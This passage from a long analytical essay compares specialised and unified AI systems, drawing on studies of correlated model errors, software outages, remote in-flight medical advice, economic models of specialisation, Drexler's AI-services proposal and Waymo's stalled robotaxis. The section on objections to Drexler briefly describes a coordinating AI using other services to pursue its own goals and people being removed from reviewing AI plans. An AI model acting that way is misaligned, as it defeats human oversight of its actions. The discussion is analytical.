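*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using the responses of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

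These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often one model is wrong when the other is, so they are not values of β. A hospital needs both figures. If the checker is wrong in 10% of the cases where the prescriber is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, comparing their answers would miss 6% of the prescriber's errors.

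Kim and colleagues also used each model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or built on a similar design. A hospital that used a strong model to measure a weaker one's errors could therefore underestimate them.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026, so it remains unclear whether models make more similar errors as they improve.

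Researchers have also found correlated errors in forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the models in that study ρ was about 0.68, and the formula gives 10/7.1, or 1.4. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. Forecasts also exaggerate the problem. If three forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong together, however independently they worked.

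*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what they are compared with. If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones even if nothing else connects them.

To see how large this effect might be, suppose all the doctor's and pharmacist's errors occur in the hardest 1% of cases, where each independently fails 10% of the time. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, and both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or once in 10,000. This is the same rate as when β was 0.1 and they shared a faulty guide, but here a new guide would not lower it. The hospital would do better to recognise the hard cases and send them to someone with more time or skill.

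In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, at the reliability the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent. Single failures are already too rare to count in any practical test, and joint failures should be rarer still.

### When everyone buys the same system

A hospital that chooses both its prescriber and its checker can at least consider whether they share a weakness, but when many organisations each choose their own AI, there may be no one considering whether those systems share one.

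*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models this problem with two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm ranks them using either a shared algorithm or its own human evaluators. The algorithm can be more accurate than either firm's evaluators, so that each firm does better with it whatever the other does. Yet in some cases the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it, because a shared ranking leads both to misjudge the same applicants, while with separate rankings one firm may spot a good applicant the other has misjudged.

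Airlines could end up in the same position. Each has good reason to buy the safest AI pilot available, but if they all buy the same one, a single hidden fault could ground every fleet. Each airline that buys it adds to that risk but would bear only part of the resulting harm.

Later work suggests that the loss may be small, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much worse a hiring market can do and concludes that monoculture, where everyone uses the same algorithm, doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and found that firms hired the least suitable people when they all used one model. They did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss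 of variety.

The same simulations show that individuals can lose out. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, yet about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable for the job. But if every hospital used similar AI, a patient with an unusual illness could ask for five opinions and get the same wrong one each time.

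### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

A region can usually cope if one hospital closes for a day, because ambulances can go elsewhere. It copes much less well if all its hospitals close on the same day, even if each one closes no more often than before.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. *Recent CrowdStrike outage* (Nadeau) reports that about 8.5 million of them crashed, nearly 1% of all Windows machines. Communications of the ACM reports that hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines grounded planes and emergency call centres had outages lasting several hours. These organisations do very different work, but they had all bought the same security software.

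On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described some hospitals that noticed little or no effect and others that delayed procedures or diverted patients. Hospitals were also affected indirectly because their local emergency call centres were down. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* later found interruptions at 759 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, more than a fifth of the interruptions involved services that patients use. The researchers detected the interruptions by probing hospitals' systems over the internet, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed.

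CrowdStrike used a program to check each update before release, but a flaw in that program let the faulty file through, according to TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*. The file relied on 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the checker contained the same mistake as the file, because it also assumed there would be 21.

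Another shared supplier failed in November 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent its servers a configuration file about twice the normal size, and the software that read the file crashed. For around three hours, many people could not reach two competing chatbots, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, or the social network X. A clinic that subscribed to both chatbots as backups for each other might have lost both.

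### Separate brands, shared parts

These outages also support the case for a combined system, because they show that separate products are not necessarily independent. Two specialist systems may use the same base model, cloud provider and security software. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined the idea that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people.

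Buyers may have no way to find out what two products share. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

If two medical systems share this much, and β in the hospital's calculation is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the separate systems would both fail in about 0.001 of cases, as often as the shared system. They would still make twice as many errors in total, so the hospital would gain no safety from buying two products instead of one.

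Defenders of a combined system can also argue that one well-maintained system is easier to repair. Suppose a fault in an AI pilot appears once in 100,000 flights. An airline with its own system and 100 flights a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to see it. If airlines with a combined 10,000 flights a day shared one system, they would see the fault in about ten days, and one correction would protect them all. With a hundred separate systems, each maker would have to find its own faults, perhaps through accidents.

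The argument that a central supplier can correct a fault everywhere is strong when the fault depends on rare circumstances, because the first failure serves as a warning to everyone else. It doesn't work when the fault affects every copy at once. CrowdStrike withdrew its update quickly, but many computers had already installed it and could no longer start, so staff had to repair them by hand. A central correction works only if the broken systems can still receive it.

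Designers can reduce β without giving up a common supplier. They can require a prescriber and its checker to use different base models, and find out which data, cloud services and software the two share. This need not reduce accuracy much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, although ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software, pointing out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and design them out instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes.

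Suppliers can also release an update to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage. An airline could install an update on one aircraft a week before the rest. This would catch a fault that stops the system from starting. It would probably not catch an error about a rare drug interaction, because the first patient to take both drugs might not fly until every aircraft had the update.

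## How a connection to specialists replaces breadth

The only doctor on a remote island has to set bones, deliver babies and treat heart attacks. She may do some of these only once or twice a year, and a city specialist would probably do each of them better. If the island gets a reliable internet connection, she can show a rash to a dermatologist and ask a cardiologist about a heart tracing. She still has to notice that something is wrong and do whatever must be done in person, but she can leave much of the rest to specialists.

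An AI flying an airliner would need very little medical knowledge as long as it could call a specialist medical system on the ground. Airlines already look after sick passengers this way, although the specialist on the ground is a human doctor.

### Medical advice from the ground

Almost all US airlines and most large international ones contract with companies that give medical advice from the ground, according to Lewis, Gawron and colleagues in *Data-Driven Estimation of the Impact of Diversions Due to In-Flight Medical Emergencies* (2021). When a passenger falls ill, the crew call a doctor by radio or satellite. If a doctor or nurse among the passengers volunteers, they examine the patient and report to the ground through the crew. The ground doctor's recommendations guide the treatment, according to *In Flight Medical Emergencies* (2018), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*. The advisory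 service also alerts the airport and local emergency services.

The ground doctor can recommend a diversion, but guidance for family doctors, also titled *In-flight Medical Emergencies*, leaves the final decision to the pilot.

The largest study of these calls is *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (Alves, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It covers 77,790 events that 84 airlines reported to one advisory centre in 2022 and 2023, or one event per 212 flights. Of these, 1.7% led to a diversion, most often for a neurological or heart problem. According to Duke Health, whose researchers led the study, the data came from MedAire, a company that sells this kind of advice.

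An earlier study found one call for every 604 flights and a diversion after 7.3% of those calls, according to Newsday's *One in 600 flights involves medical emergency, study says*. The two studies' medical diversion rates are closer when measured per flight, at about one in 8,300 in the earlier study and about one in 12,500 in the later one. Much of the difference in the per-call rates may therefore come from crews calling about milder problems, or from how each study counted calls.

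These figures show that remote advice can work on a very large scale, but not that it works better than having a doctor aboard, because nobody assigned doctors to flights at random. Alves and colleagues found that the odds of a diversion were almost eight times as high when a physician volunteered. *Surgical and medical emergencies on board European aircraft*, a study of 10,189 cases on two airlines, found that a physician was aboard in 77.4% of the diversions. Doctors may be more cautious than cabin crew, or crews may look harder for a doctor when a passenger seems seriously ill.

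The ground doctor also depends on what people aboard can find out. Lewis and colleagues looked at 351 medical diversions on domestic US flights. When a medical volunteer was aboard, the ground service made the final recommendation to divert in 55% of cases and the pilot made it in the rest. Without a volunteer, the ground service's share fell to 27%, perhaps because ground doctors are less willing to commit themselves when nobody trained has examined the patient.

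A study of 4,068 medical events at a Hong Kong airline described the need to divert a flight as a balance between how close help is on the ground and what is available on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the study recommended more specialised training for crews and better tools for communicating with ground doctors.

### Market size and coordination costs

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise, which is why a remote doctor has to be a generalist. In his example, a nail-maker could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year, but in the remote Scottish Highlands he couldn't sell even 1,000 a year. He would have to do other work as well.

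A connection lets specialists serve more customers. The 84 airlines in the study by Alves and colleagues made a total of about 107 calls a day, or little more than one each. An average airline couldn't keep a team of emergency doctors busy day and night, but 84 airlines together can. The doctors also see far more in-flight emergencies than they would if each worked for one airline.

Learning a specialty takes the same time and effort however often the knowledge is used, so it is most worthwhile when that knowledge is in constant use. Garicano and Hubbard, in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, build a model of organisations around this effect and examine it with data on thousands of US law offices. A lawyer who has mastered one field benefits if colleagues handle the routine work and send her the cases that need her expertise.

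In 1992 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits the division of work more than market size does. A large city has many doctors with the same narrow specialty, so the market could support an even finer division. But specialists may misunderstand each other, deliver late or pursue different aims.

Their argument balances two quantities. As a team adds specialists, each person becomes more productive, but coordination takes more effort. In an invented example, a team of n specialists produces 10√n per person before coordination costs, and coordination costs each person c × n. What remains is

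10√n − c × n

and this is largest when n = (5/c)². If c is 1, the best team has 25 members. If better communication halves c, the best team has 100. The fourfold increase depends on the formula chosen here, but cheaper coordination generally favours narrower jobs.

The need for coordination is one reason to be careful about generalizing from the airliner example. One call to a medical service takes little coordination, but if a system consulted fifty specialists about every flight, the added messages and misunderstandings could outweigh the benefit of their skill.

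### What the front line has to know

Even with a connection to specialists, someone has to decide which problems to solve on the spot and which to pass on. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows why organisations often let front-line workers handle common or easy problems while specialists take the rare or hard ones. His theory applies when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. If every illness came with a label naming the right specialist, front-line workers could just forward the patient.

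A simple rule captures the trade-off. Suppose the island doctor meets a certain problem f times a year, each referral costs h, and keeping up the skill to treat it herself costs c a year. Referring every case costs f × h, so she should keep the skill only if

f × h > c, or f > c/h

Cheaper communication reduces what a clinician has to know. Suppose each skill costs $2,000 a year to maintain (the numbers here are invented). If a referral means a $1,000 boat trip, she should be able to treat anything she sees more than twice a year. If it means a $50 video call, she needs only the skills she uses more than 40 times a year, so she still treats sore throats and sprains but refers most of the rest.

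Cheaper learning has the opposite effect. If better training cut the cost of maintaining a skill to $100 a year, the threshold with video calls would fall back to two cases, and she would again treat most problems herself. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) model a whole economy and also find that cheaper learning and cheaper communication push organisations in opposite directions. In an earlier version of the paper, they conclude that people who can ask others for directions learn less than they would in isolation.

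Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this theory that also shows how many workers one specialist can support. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and a worker with knowledge z can solve the fraction z of them alone. Each request for help takes a share h of the specialist's time, whether or not the specialist knows the answer. The specialist is fully occupied when the number of workers, n, satisfies

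h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If workers can solve 80% of problems and each request takes a tenth of the specialist's time, one specialist can support 50 workers. If better communication halves the time per request, the same specialist can support 50 workers who can solve only 60%.

The team still solves as many problems as before, because in this model a problem goes unsolved only if it is too hard for the specialist. Extra knowledge on the front line only saves the specialist's time, and it saves less when each request takes less time.

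The model assumes that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, which may not be true of an AI. Suppose a screen in the cabin handles simple complaints itself and calls the ground about serious ones. If it recognises 90% of serious cases and the ground service treats 99% of those correctly, about 89% of seriously ill passengers get the right treatment. An onboard medical system that handled every complaint and treated 92% of serious cases correctly would do better, despite being less skilled than the ground service. These percentages are invented, but they show that a screen with little medical knowledge still needs to be very good at recognising emergencies.

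If calls are cheap enough, the cabin system can pass every complaint to the ground service. The ground service would then receive many cases of airsickness, but the cabin system wouldn't have to distinguish indigestion from a heart attack.

### AI at the front line and behind it

Ide and Talamàs then add AI to the hierarchy, treating it as a way to turn computing power into any number of workers who all know the same things. When AI knows about as much as the economy's front-line workers, it takes over routine work, and more people move into handling exceptions. An AI as knowledgeable as the economy's specialists instead advises the least knowledgeable people, and some human specialists move into routine work.

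An airline could use AI aboard the plane to handle fainting and nausea and refer chest pain to a human doctor. Or it could use AI on the ground to advise the flight attendants, much as doctors do now. Regulators might prefer AI that only gives advice. In the model, this restriction helps the people who know least but lowers total output.

No firm in the model uses the same AI at both levels, because an AI can't solve a problem that an identical copy has already failed to solve. If the airliner carried the same medical model that ran on the ground, with the same tuning and information, asking the ground for medical advice would add nothing.

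In the model, weaker AI systems also have only a limited role. If two systems need about the same computing power, every firm uses the better one, and the weaker one is used only if it is much cheaper to run. To take invented prices, a small model aboard might cost 1 cent a question and solve 90% of problems, while a large model on the ground costs 20 cents a question. Trying the small model first and sending only the unsolved problems to the ground would cost an average of 3 cents a question, compared with 20 cents for sending everything. In such a case, the front line and the specialist can both be AI.

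However, the model puts all knowledge on one scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Flying and medicine don't fit on one scale, because an excellent cardiologist may be unable to land an aircraft. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows knowledge to vary in several directions, so that nobody can rank two specialists from better to worse. An organisation can then combine them to solve problems that neither could solve alone. The paper mainly analyses people working with AI, but its model can also describe two kinds of AI.

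The decision to divert the airliner is a problem of this sort because it depends on both the medical system's estimate of how long the passenger can wait and the flying system's list of airports within reach.

### A fleet of 1,000 aircraft

An airline with 1,000 aircraft has to decide whether to put medical skill aboard each one or call a shared service. All the figures in this example are invented, apart from a few that come from the studies of medical calls. Each aircraft has 20 medical calls a year. Medical skill aboard costs $50,000 a year per aircraft. The shared service costs the airline $5 million a year plus $1,000 a call. For a fleet of N aircraft with k calls each, the service costs

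$5,000,000/N + $1,000 × k

per aircraft. With 1,000 aircraft and 20 calls each, this is $5,000 + $20,000, or $25,000. The connection costs half as much as skill aboard and saves the airline $25 million a year.

The answer depends on fleet size. An airline with 100 aircraft would pay $70,000 per aircraft for its own service, so putting the skill aboard would be cheaper. Its own service becomes the cheaper option at about 167 aircraft. This is Smith's limit again, and small airlines can avoid it by sharing one service, as the 84 airlines did.

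If the medical skill is software, the developer pays to create it once, and each extra copy costs very little. If copying cuts the cost of onboard skill to $10,000 per aircraft, that change alone makes it less expensive than the $25,000 connection, and the airline saves $15 million a year by putting the skill on each aircraft instead of connecting to specialists.

The conclusion can reverse again when one of the other figures changes.

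| Situation | Skill aboard, per aircraft | Shared service, per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 20 calls a year, expensive skill aboard | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 20 calls a year, copied software aboard | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 3.4 calls a year, copied software aboard | $10,000 | $8,400 |
| 20 calls a year, software at both ends and $100 a call | $10,000 | $7,000 |

Twenty calls a year is a lot for one aircraft. With one call in every 212 flights, an aircraft would have to make nearly 12 flights a day to reach that number. An aircraft that makes two long flights a day would have about 3.4 calls a year, and the shared service would then be slightly cheaper than even copied software.

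The comparison in the second row also assumes that only the aircraft benefits from copying. A price of $1,000 a call makes sense for a human doctor, but the ground service could run the same software. If that cut the price to $100 a call, the connection would again be cheaper. Cheap copying therefore favours breadth only when the savings apply mainly to the aircraft, or when the aircraft makes so many calls that even cheap ones add up.

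Mistakes can cost more than either service. Lewis and colleagues put the average cost of a medical diversion at about $38,000 for domestic US flights, counting aircraft operations and passengers' time. Other estimates range from $3,000 to $893,000. At 20 calls a year, each percentage point added to the diversion rate costs about $7,600 per aircraft. If the software aboard led to diversions in 3.7% of cases and the ground service in 1.7%, the difference would cancel the $15,000 saved by copying. This calculation leaves out the much greater harm when a passenger who needs a hospital doesn't get to one.

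Even when it is cheaper to have medical skill aboard, the airline doesn't have to build it into the system that flies the aircraft. It could install a separate medical system on its own computer in every aircraft. The fleet example therefore shows where the medical skill should be, but not whether one system should do both jobs.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends the idea of shared specialists to everything that AI might do. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. This is his alternative to the common expectation that developers will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as a single self-improving agent with very broad abilities. By his definition, the services can together do anything that an AGI could do.

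He argues that people want AI for what it can do, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every skill. People need a way to add skills when they want them, so the collection must include services that develop new services. Another service can coordinate the rest and give the user a single point of contact. He concludes that companies would have little practical reason to build the single agent, which would be harder to make and riskier.

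He also argues that human limits aren't the only reason for specialisation. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Whoever manages a chemical company needs to know something about both, but not most of what the chemists know.

This coordination requires matching each task to a service. Drexler suggests representing both as lists of numbers, called vectors, with similar tasks having similar vectors. A system can then compare a task with each service by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the system calculates this by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results.

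In a simplified, invented example, two numbers represent each service and question, the first for medicine and the second for flying. The medical service is (1, 0) and the route-planning service is (0, 1). The crew ask, "Can he wait until we reach London?", which is represented as (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.8 for the medical service and 0.6 for route planning, so a system that picks only the closest match calls the medical service. But the answer also depends on the weather and the route. Drexler would allow the coordinating service to consult both, but it has to detect that the question needs two answers.

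Real systems would use vectors with hundreds of numbers or more. Drexler cites a method that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty, but sending a heart patient's case to the wrong service does far more harm than a bad product recommendation.

If no existing service fits, the collection has to develop one, and Drexler accepts that this makes the first use slower. For high-stakes work, the delay could be much longer than he suggests, because the new service would also need a safety case and perhaps a regulator's approval. That delay may be acceptable to an airline that plans to carry a new type of medical device next year, but the service would come too late to help a passenger who is already ill.

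In Drexler's terms, a service can have broad knowledge while its task stays narrow. A translation system, for example, translates better with extensive knowledge of the world, but it can use that knowledge only to translate. His proposal therefore fits fairly well with separate products built on one base model, though he wrote before such models became the usual starting point for AI products.

Drexler claims that using services has safety advantages because engineers can test each one separately, reuse the ones that work well, and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals. But services built on the same base model may share its errors, so their independence isn't guaranteed. Drexler also warns that the services could help people cause harm, or help someone build the dangerous single agent they were supposed to make unnecessary.

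### Early objections to Drexler

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an essay whose author had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, accepts part of this forecast. It expects AI services to replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them. But it argues that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with one unified system.

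Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the essay, its author had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's views in mind and constantly revise it, and couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands and one that writes. People can design the divisions between the parts and the messages they exchange, but a system trained as a whole may find better divisions and messages that nobody can understand.

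This objection is much stronger for essays than for the airliner, where the medical and flying jobs already have a clear boundary and human doctors and pilots have exchanged short messages across it for years. The objection is also stronger within medicine, where the same evidence about a patient may affect the diagnosis, the choice of drug and the dose. Splitting those decisions among three services could lose information that one medical system would keep.

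The essay also argues that if many services need the same mental abilities, putting them in one system will be more efficient. Separate products already gain some of this efficiency by sharing a base model. But sharing a base model doesn't address the essay's further point that a unified system might learn new tasks as quickly as people do, so developers would no longer have to prepare a service for each one.

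The coordinating service may also need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long plans, because it has to combine other services for any task that comes up. The essay warns that the coordinator could use those services to pursue its own goals. Drexler would probably divide the coordinator into bounded services too, and the dispute would then be about how well the divided version works.

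Some readers at the time asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Others replied that such a pair would still be easier to control than a single agent, because a person could read the plan before the second service acted on it. This protection lasts only as long as someone reads the plan. The essay predicts that companies will remove people from these decisions once the AI's advice is better than theirs, and Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

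An airliner doesn't need such a powerful coordinator. It only has to recognise a medical problem, call the right service and pass the answer to the crew and the flying system. Designers could limit it to a fixed list of services and messages. It then couldn't handle many unexpected requests, but few are likely to be urgent enough to justify a coordinator that can do anything.

### Whether copying makes specialists unnecessary

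Some people who expect AI to become much more general have a more basic objection to these models, which is that economists are describing human limits. People take years to learn a profession, can't copy their knowledge to someone else, and can't practise law and medicine at the same time. They need markets, contracts and managers because they can't merge into one larger mind.

An AI has few of these limits, according to this argument. Once one system has learned medicine, its developer can copy the trained parameters onto thousands of machines, so separate specialists would make little sense. Supporters also point out that the strongest general models tend to lead at almost every kind of task, and that each new version soon incorporates the methods that gave specialist products an advantage. The medical comparisons only partly support this, since general models won some and lost others.

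The island doctor has to choose between skills because she has one brain and a limited number of years. Copying removes that limit for AI, since a server can store a cardiology model and a dermatology model side by side. It doesn't follow that the two should become one system. Developers can easily copy a whole medical model, but they can't yet copy medical skill from one network into another like a file. They would usually have to train the second network again, which can damage its existing skills.

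Critics of the argument make a similar comparison with ordinary software. A programmer can copy a library in seconds, but still has to make it work with the rest of the program and check that it contains nothing harmful. For high-stakes work, this checking may take far more work than the copying.

They also point out that a model needs different information for each job. A general model may be excellent at both law and medicine, but it needs the contract for one and the patient's records for the other. Its context can hold only so much text, so developers can't give every instance everything the others have learned. Once one instance has the medical records and another has the flight plan, the two are specialised in practice even though their parameters are identical.

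Defenders of the unified view reply that most jobs need less private information than this suggests. A person can become competent at most jobs within a few years, and much of that time is spent learning general professional skills that the AI would already have. The remaining knowledge, such as who the clients are and what they want, might fit into a short summary. A single system could then switch between jobs by loading the right summary for each.

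This is a good answer when the only obstacle is the amount of information. A summary of the passenger's medical history may take a page, which a flying system could easily read. The answer is weaker when the information is secret or requires permission to see. A hospital may be willing to show a patient's records to an approved medical service but not to an airline's flight computer. A single system that could switch freely between the two jobs would need the access that both require, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

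The ground service also has information that a copy of its model would lack. It knows which hospital near the diversion airport has a heart team on duty, and it can arrange for an ambulance to meet the aircraft. Someone has to collect these facts during the flight and send them up. So even an airliner with an excellent medical system aboard would still need a connection, though less for advice on treating chest pain than for finding out where the passenger could get treatment.

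## When the connection is slow or lost

The link between an airliner and a medical system on the ground might be down when a passenger develops chest pain. A combined system on board would still have its own medical skill. A short calculation shows how reliable the link must be to offset that advantage.

Let a be the link's availability, meaning the probability that the crew can reach the specialist and get an answer in time when they need one. The specialist treats a share s of patients successfully. The combined system, a generalist with less medical skill, succeeds with a share g. A flying system with no medical skill succeeds with a share f, mostly patients who would have recovered anyway. An aircraft that relies on the connection alone succeeds with probability

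a × s + (1 − a) × f

and this is higher than g when

a > (g − f)/(s − f)

With the invented values s = 0.95, g = 0.85 and f = 0.30, the connection beats the combined system only if a is above 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85.

The airline could also use both. The combined system would call the specialist when it could and treat the patient itself when it couldn't. Compared with the connection alone, this fallback adds

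(1 − a) × (g − f)

to the success rate.

| Availability | Connection alone | Combined system alone | Connection with the combined system as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9435 | 0.85 | 0.949 |
| 0.85 | 0.8525 | 0.85 | 0.935 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

At an availability of 0.99, the fallback adds 0.0055, so it saves about one patient in 180. At 0.60, it adds 0.22 and saves more than one in five. An airline with a very good link would therefore gain little from training its flying system in medicine, and would still have to get the larger system approved.

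### Availability when someone needs help

A satellite company that advertises 99% availability usually means that its link works 99% of the time. The model's input should instead be the share of emergencies in which the link works.

Suppose an aircraft spends 1% of its flying time in rough weather, and the link is down for half of that time and 0.5% of the rest. The link then works about 99% of the time. Suppose also that half of all serious injuries happen in rough weather, because turbulence throws people around the cabin. The link would work for only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.995, or about 75%, of the seriously injured passengers. With the values above, the combined system would do better for them, even though the link's advertised availability is far above the threshold. Chest pain has little to do with the weather, so the 99% figure may be about right for a heart patient.

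A specialist can also be unreachable because too many others are calling. The medical advice centre that 84 airlines share gets a call about every 13 minutes, which a small team can handle because passengers on different flights usually fall ill at different times. But if spoiled meals from one kitchen made passengers ill on 50 flights and all the crews called at once, five doctors spending 20 minutes on each call would take three hours to reach the last crews. An AI specialist could answer all 50 at once, but only if its operator had enough spare computing power.

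Availability also depends on the deadline, because an answer that comes too late doesn't help. Suppose the ground service answers 60% of calls within two minutes and 99% within twenty. Over the same link, its availability is 0.60 for a passenger who has stopped breathing and needs an answer within two minutes, and 0.99 for one with a rash who can wait twenty.

The onboard system also needs a rule for how long to wait for a reply from the ground. If a patient needs treatment within ten minutes and the onboard system takes three minutes to work out what to do, it can wait at most seven minutes before starting. It would do better to start working out the treatment when it calls the ground.

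### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo was running driverless taxis there. These cars do one job and get remote help from human specialists, so the case tests the availability model and not the merits of broad AI.

The cars had most of the skill they needed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm its choice before it crossed, a precaution Waymo had adopted when its fleet was small. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers.

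ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars probably stopped more than once, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 800. Some accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars.

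The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the stalled Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). From July 2026, state law requires companies like Waymo to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

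It's less clear whether the link failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that poor connectivity kept some cars stationary for longer. Waymo blames only the backlog. A failed link and a backlog would both count as unavailability in the model, but they need different remedies, since a second radio link wouldn't shorten a backlog.

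KQED reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, although SFCTA says that Waymo declined to disclose the ratio at the same hearing. If 800 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, all 70 operators would have needed five and a half minutes to reach the last cars. By then the first cars might have come to another dark signal and asked again. The order of the answers also mattered. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

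The fleet had a safe state, which was to pull over and park, but Waymo was slow to use it. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the company said at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, and the company paused the service at 6 p.m. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

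Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the number of calls, and it takes little extra work because the cars could already cross such junctions. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings goes further and calls on the federal government to require backup remote operations. Koopman says in the same article that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be much harder to handle than a power cut, because it might block roads and cut the phone networks at the same time.

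Waymo has since used its safe state earlier. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars got stuck on flooded streets in the city in November 2026 before the company paused service. Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in the city, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Parked cars don't need help with a flooded street, but the city has no robotaxis until the pause ends.

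### Medical care on the way to Mars

Astronauts in low Earth orbit can talk to doctors on the ground in real time and get home quickly, so the medical officer on the International Space Station has not had to be a physician. A crew on the way to Mars could do neither. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that a signal would take up to about 22 minutes each way. On the longer missions they studied, a crew at Mars would wait at least 30 to 42 minutes for an answer to a question. The Sun would also come between the crew and Earth once per mission and disrupt contact for two to three weeks.

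On a 1,000-day mission, a two-week gap would leave the link working almost 99% of the time, but the link would be of almost no use during a cardiac arrest. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight*, a guideline from German and European societies of aerospace medicine, notes that successful resuscitation often takes less than 15 minutes, while a reply from Earth would take between 6 and 46 minutes. It recommends asking for advice only if someone who isn't treating the patient is free to make the call.

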